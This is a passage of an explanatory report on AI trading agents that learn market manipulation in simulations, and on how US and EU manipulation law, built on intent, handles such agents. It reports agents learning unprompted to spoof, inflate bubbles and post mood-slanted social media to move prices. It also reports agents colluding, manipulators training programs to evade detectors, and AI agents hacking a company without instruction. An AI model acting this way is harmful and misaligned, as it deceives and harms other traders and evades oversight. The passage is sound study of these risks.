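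In the other paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the agents a way to anticipate future events and plan. They also put momentum traders, who buy when the price is rising, in the market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls these traders positive-feedback investors. When the asset's value went up, the planning agents together pushed the price well above it, drew in the momentum traders, and then sold as the price came back down. The agents learned on their own to coordinate and create this bubble. Simpler agents that only reacted to past results did not do this.

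Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading agent a way outside the order book to influence other traders. The agent chose how much to buy or sell, and also chose a number between −1 and 1. A language model then wrote a social media post about the stock whose mood matched that number, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Another trader in the simulation read a sample of posts and traded on their general mood. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what either of its choices did.

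The agent that posted made an average profit of about $803 per session, 50% more than the $533 made by an otherwise similar agent that did not post. Byrd concludes that it learned to use the posts to move prices in its favour. This is weaker evidence than the spoofing result. Profits for most of the nine stocks had a standard deviation of more than $1,300 across runs, and the posting agent did worse on two of them. Byrd tested these agents only on the hour of data they had trained on. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2 more per session on average, so most of the agent's extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, such as the recorded orders that made up the rest of the market.

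### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that experiments like these transfer well because people may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, but a trading algorithm won't act differently just because it is being tested. This seems right about the algorithm, but the other traders in the simulated market may not respond as real traders would, and manipulation works only if other traders respond in the right way.

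In most of these studies, the victims cannot learn. Byrd's ten order-book traders lost about $757,000 a day because of the unrestricted spoofer but kept trading the same way. Real firms would change their methods or leave within days. The recorded orders in Byrd's 2025 study cannot react, because people placed them before the experiment began. Both limitations probably exaggerate how much a manipulator could earn.

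The spoofers in Byrd's and Wang and Wellman's markets didn't face an exchange or regulator that might fine them, either. An agent would also need somewhere to practise. Learning by trial and error in a live market costs real money, and the agent's early attempts might attract attention. A firm could train it in a simulator first, but the agent may then learn to exploit quirks that the real market doesn't have.

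Other simplifications make the agents look less capable than real ones might be. Byrd's spoofing agent chose among six actions using a table of scores, and it trained for only ten simulated days. A trading firm could train a much stronger learner on far more data. The simulations are therefore good evidence that profit-seeking agents can discover manipulation, but they don't reliably show how often agents would manipulate or how much money they would make from it.

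More realistic victims would help to narrow this down. Byrd suggests replacing the trader that reads social media with one that learns when posts are worth trusting. Wang and Wellman's traders could already switch strategies, but only among eleven fixed ones.

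## Manipulation law, intent and the duties of designers and regulators

Byrd's agent learned to spoof although nobody told it to. If a US firm ran such an agent in a real market, the firm's legal position would depend largely on what its people intended or knew.

### What a US manipulation claim must prove

Most US manipulation claims require a manipulative act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. In 1976 the Supreme Court described scienter as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The case concerned Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main anti-fraud provision for shares and bonds. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have known about it.

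The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces a separate statute for futures, such as the oil contracts that Coscia traded. Under the traditional claim, the CFTC must show that a trader was able to influence prices, specifically intended to do so, and caused an artificial price. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a claim that is easier to prove and also covers reckless deception. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, approve of the lower standard of proof but warn that the new rules are broad enough to invite abuse.

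Dodd-Frank also banned spoofing by name, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The government does not have to show that the price moved, but it must prove intent. Suppose a trader offers 122 lots and cancels 200 milliseconds later. The order was illegal if he planned from the start to cancel it, but not if he wanted it to trade and then changed his mind. Under CFTC guidance from 2013, recklessness is not enough for spoofing.

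Intent matters at least as much when someone manipulates a benchmark, because the trades are real. Paying $102 for shares worth $100 is just an expensive purchase unless the buyer did it to raise the benchmark.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Coscia of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, after deliberating for about an hour. It was the first criminal conviction under the spoofing ban. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

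Jeremiah Park, the programmer who wrote Coscia's software, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The jury also learned how the program cancelled its large orders and how rarely they traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of the large ones did.

On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague, since honest traders also place orders that they may cancel. The court answered that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. For example, an order to buy at $29.95 that the trader will cancel if the price of oil falls is a real offer until then.

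If a program had learned the same tactic, there would be no Park to testify and no hand-written cancellation rule, only the trading records.

### When nobody asked for the tactic

In every row, a firm's program trades exactly as Coscia's did, and only what the people at the firm know changes. US courts have little precedent for a program that learned to spoof, so every row after the first is a prediction.

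| What people at the firm did | Spoofing | Reckless deception | Failure to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned the tactic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw it in testing and went live anyway | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored clear warnings | Only if wilfully blind | Probably | Yes |
| Never checked | No | If the danger was obvious | Probably |
| Checked carefully and missed it | No | No | Probably not |

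If a manager reads in a test report that the agent profits by placing and cancelling large orders, and then lets it trade with real money, the manager has adopted that plan, and this should hold even if the agent learned the plan in training.

If an exchange sends a manager two alerts about a trading agent's cancellations and the manager never opens them, that looks reckless, but recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. Prosecutors could still argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing something if they thought it very likely and deliberately avoided finding out.

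If a firm never checked whether its trading program might learn to spoof, whether it was reckless depends largely on how obvious the danger was. In 2010 a firm could plausibly have claimed that it never imagined a profit-seeking program would learn to do this. That claim is less plausible now that Byrd, Cartea and others have published their experiments, at least for a firm that lets a learning agent place and cancel orders freely. The research may make recklessness easier to prove by making the danger well known.

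The claims fail most clearly when the firm tested the agent carefully but missed the tactic. Other traders lose as much as Coscia's victims did, but nobody had a guilty state of mind. A company's intent comes from the people who act for it, not from its software. An investigator could test whether the program still profits when it can't cancel orders. The result would be good evidence of how the strategy works, but not of what anyone at the firm intended. The law firm Ropes & Gray discusses the same difficulty under Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute in *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026).

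Prosecutors have struggled to hold designers liable even when a human trader clearly spoofed. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. At Thakkar's 2019 trial, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped them. The dispute was over whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with the software. The designer of a general learning program would usually know even less about what it will do.

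Failure to supervise is the most promising claim against a firm that did not know about the manipulation. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, notes that many CFTC claims require a culpable mental state, and examines failure to supervise as a claim against firms whose automated systems trade improperly. Scopino worked for the CFTC but wrote in a personal capacity. Regulation 166.3 requires firms registered with the CFTC to supervise their business diligently. In 2017 Citigroup paid $25 million over more than 2,500 instances of spoofing by five traders, and the CFTC's case included a failure to supervise them.

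The SEC has a comparable rule that requires brokers to keep risk controls on the orders they send to exchanges. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 for breaking this rule, although no one alleged that its $440 million loss was intentional.

The duty to supervise under Regulation 166.3 applies only to registered firms, and some firms that trade only their own money do not have to register. The regulation also requires only diligent supervision, so a firm that supervised well and still missed the spoofing would probably not be liable.

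### What Wellman and his co-authors propose

Wellman and Rajan call for clearer boundaries, norms and enforcement only in general terms. But they point out, following earlier work on high-frequency trading, that traders, software engineers and quantitative analysts answer to separate professional bodies, so somebody needs to set standards for the whole organisation. This separation is a problem for learned manipulation because an engineer may choose the reward, an analyst may confirm that the agent is profitable, and a trader may switch it on, with none of them responsible for checking where the profit comes from.

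Wellman's public arbitrage agents, which would search without trading, could alert regulators to price relations that private agents are probably exploiting. But they would give little warning of spoofing, because an agent that never places orders cannot learn how other traders react to them.

In 2021 Wellman went much further in a draft with Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg and Megan Shearer, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* Their central proposal is to define manipulation by conduct, so a regulator would ask what the orders did to the market. A firm that tested its trading agent carefully would no longer escape liability just because nobody there had a guilty state of mind.

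Wellman and Rajan pair this with civil enforcement, lighter penalties and a lower burden of proof. The combination makes sense because imprisoning someone for a tactic they did not know about would be unfair, but taking back the profit and adding a moderate fine is easier to defend. These penalties would also give the owner of a profitable agent a reason to find out how it makes its money.

Other proposals in the draft would apply before harm occurs. Brokers would check the orders they pass on, and firms would face licensing and impact assessments. Broker checks look more useful now that small investors can connect their own agents, since a customer who rents a ready-made agent is unlikely to test it for spoofing. Impact assessments have the same weakness as Byrd's detector, because testers can only report the kinds of manipulation they recognise.

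The draft also supports periodic auctions, like the once-a-second matching that Wellman proposed in 2009. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he suggested half a second. Coscia's large sell orders lasted less than a quarter of a second, so he could usually have placed and cancelled them between two auctions, when nobody could trade. Periodic auctions would stop the tactic only if the exchange also hid the waiting orders. Otherwise a spoofer could display large orders, let other traders adjust their prices, and cancel just before the auction.

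Wellman told senators that existing law generally assumes people make the decisions. He called the resulting gap an "AI loophole" and asked whether the law holds people who deploy AI systems accountable for decisions the systems make. His example was an agent from his group that learned to manipulate a benchmark.

Wellman also warned that when regulators train programs to spot manipulation, manipulators can use any improvement in the detector to train programs that evade it. In his group's studies, evading detection also made the manipulation weaker, though he could not promise it always would. He also expects deliberate abuse, and says in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that "supercharged manipulation is likely".

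Three months after the testimony, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the FAIRR Act, a bill to make those who deploy an AI model responsible for its compliance with securities law. It did not pass in that Congress. Rauterberg (2025) raises the possibility in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that AI will make securities law less important, because regulators have focused on what public companies say and how their shares trade.

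### The case against more regulation

*Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* argues that trading systems have largely improved markets without heavy regulation. Some of Wellman's research supports this. He told the Senate that algorithmic market making improves efficiency and can help investors, particularly when trading is thin and the market makers compete. In busy markets, however, it can take money from investors. The argument is therefore stronger against broad limits on automated trading than against rules aimed at specific practices.

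A rule that didn't require intent could also punish honest cancellations. Market makers constantly cancel orders because they can lose money on offers based on old prices. If they risked a fine for each cancellation that looked suspicious, they would probably post smaller orders at worse prices, and ordinary investors would pay more to trade.

Byrd's detector made 37 mistakes on about 522,000 sequences. If an exchange ran an equally accurate detector on 10 million sequences a day, 100 of them spoofing, the detector would flag about 700 legitimate sequences along with the 100 spoofing ones, assuming all its mistakes were false alarms. The ratio could be much worse in real markets, which are messier than Byrd's simulation.

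This is a good reason not to impose penalties automatically, but a weaker objection to a conduct rule that looks at a pattern over weeks. Coscia's large orders almost never traded on any day, and it is hard to think of an honest strategy with that record. The hard cases resemble the algorithms Cartea and colleagues studied, which sometimes benefit when the large order trades. A regulator would have to decide whether such an order misleads anyone, and reasonable people could disagree.

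### How the European Union treats intent

The European Union already has a rule that depends mainly on effects. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Traders can defend themselves by showing they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The regulation mentions algorithmic strategies and cancelled orders. National regulators must be able to fine companies at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for manipulation.

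A firm whose agent learned to spoof could therefore break the European rule even if nobody at the firm knew. A separate law, MiFID II, requires algorithmic trading firms to have controls that prevent their systems from being used for market abuse. Criminal punishment still depends on intent, since a 2014 directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

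Intent matters in the civil cases too. Whether an order for 122 lots gave a false signal depends partly on whether the trader was willing to buy or sell 122 lots. If a learning program placed the order, a regulator would have to infer this willingness from the program's behaviour, such as how it responds when somebody starts to fill the order.

Enforcement may be a bigger weakness than the definition. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* questions whether the system can credibly deter AI misconduct. Trading across national borders makes abuse harder to detect, and opaque self-learning systems make it harder to decide who is liable. Removing intent from the definition only partly solves these problems.

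### Where regulators stand in late 2026

US regulators are still asking how existing rules apply to trading agents. In September 2026 the CFTC announced a series of public forums on new financial technology, and on 28 October it held the first, on AI and "agentic finance". One session covered which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). The agenda included no regulatory decision.

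At the forum, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable when software trades cryptocurrency for its users. He gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, which means locking it up to earn rewards (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He promised a "grounded" approach that also considers the risks, and asked the industry for feedback (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice (*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

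The Bank of England has focused on financial stability. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In June 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told central bankers that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

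In November 2026, Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Laws based on intent do little to address these dangers, because agents that learn to avoid competing, as Goldstein's did, have made no agreement that a US prosecutor could prove, and a crash can happen without anyone intending it.

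Joseph Hall, a US lawyer and partner at Davis Polk, wrote in June 2026 that manipulation law has always assumed that somebody means to mislead other traders, and that AI agents threaten this assumption (Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*). After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything can substitute for scienter if no person is behind the crime.
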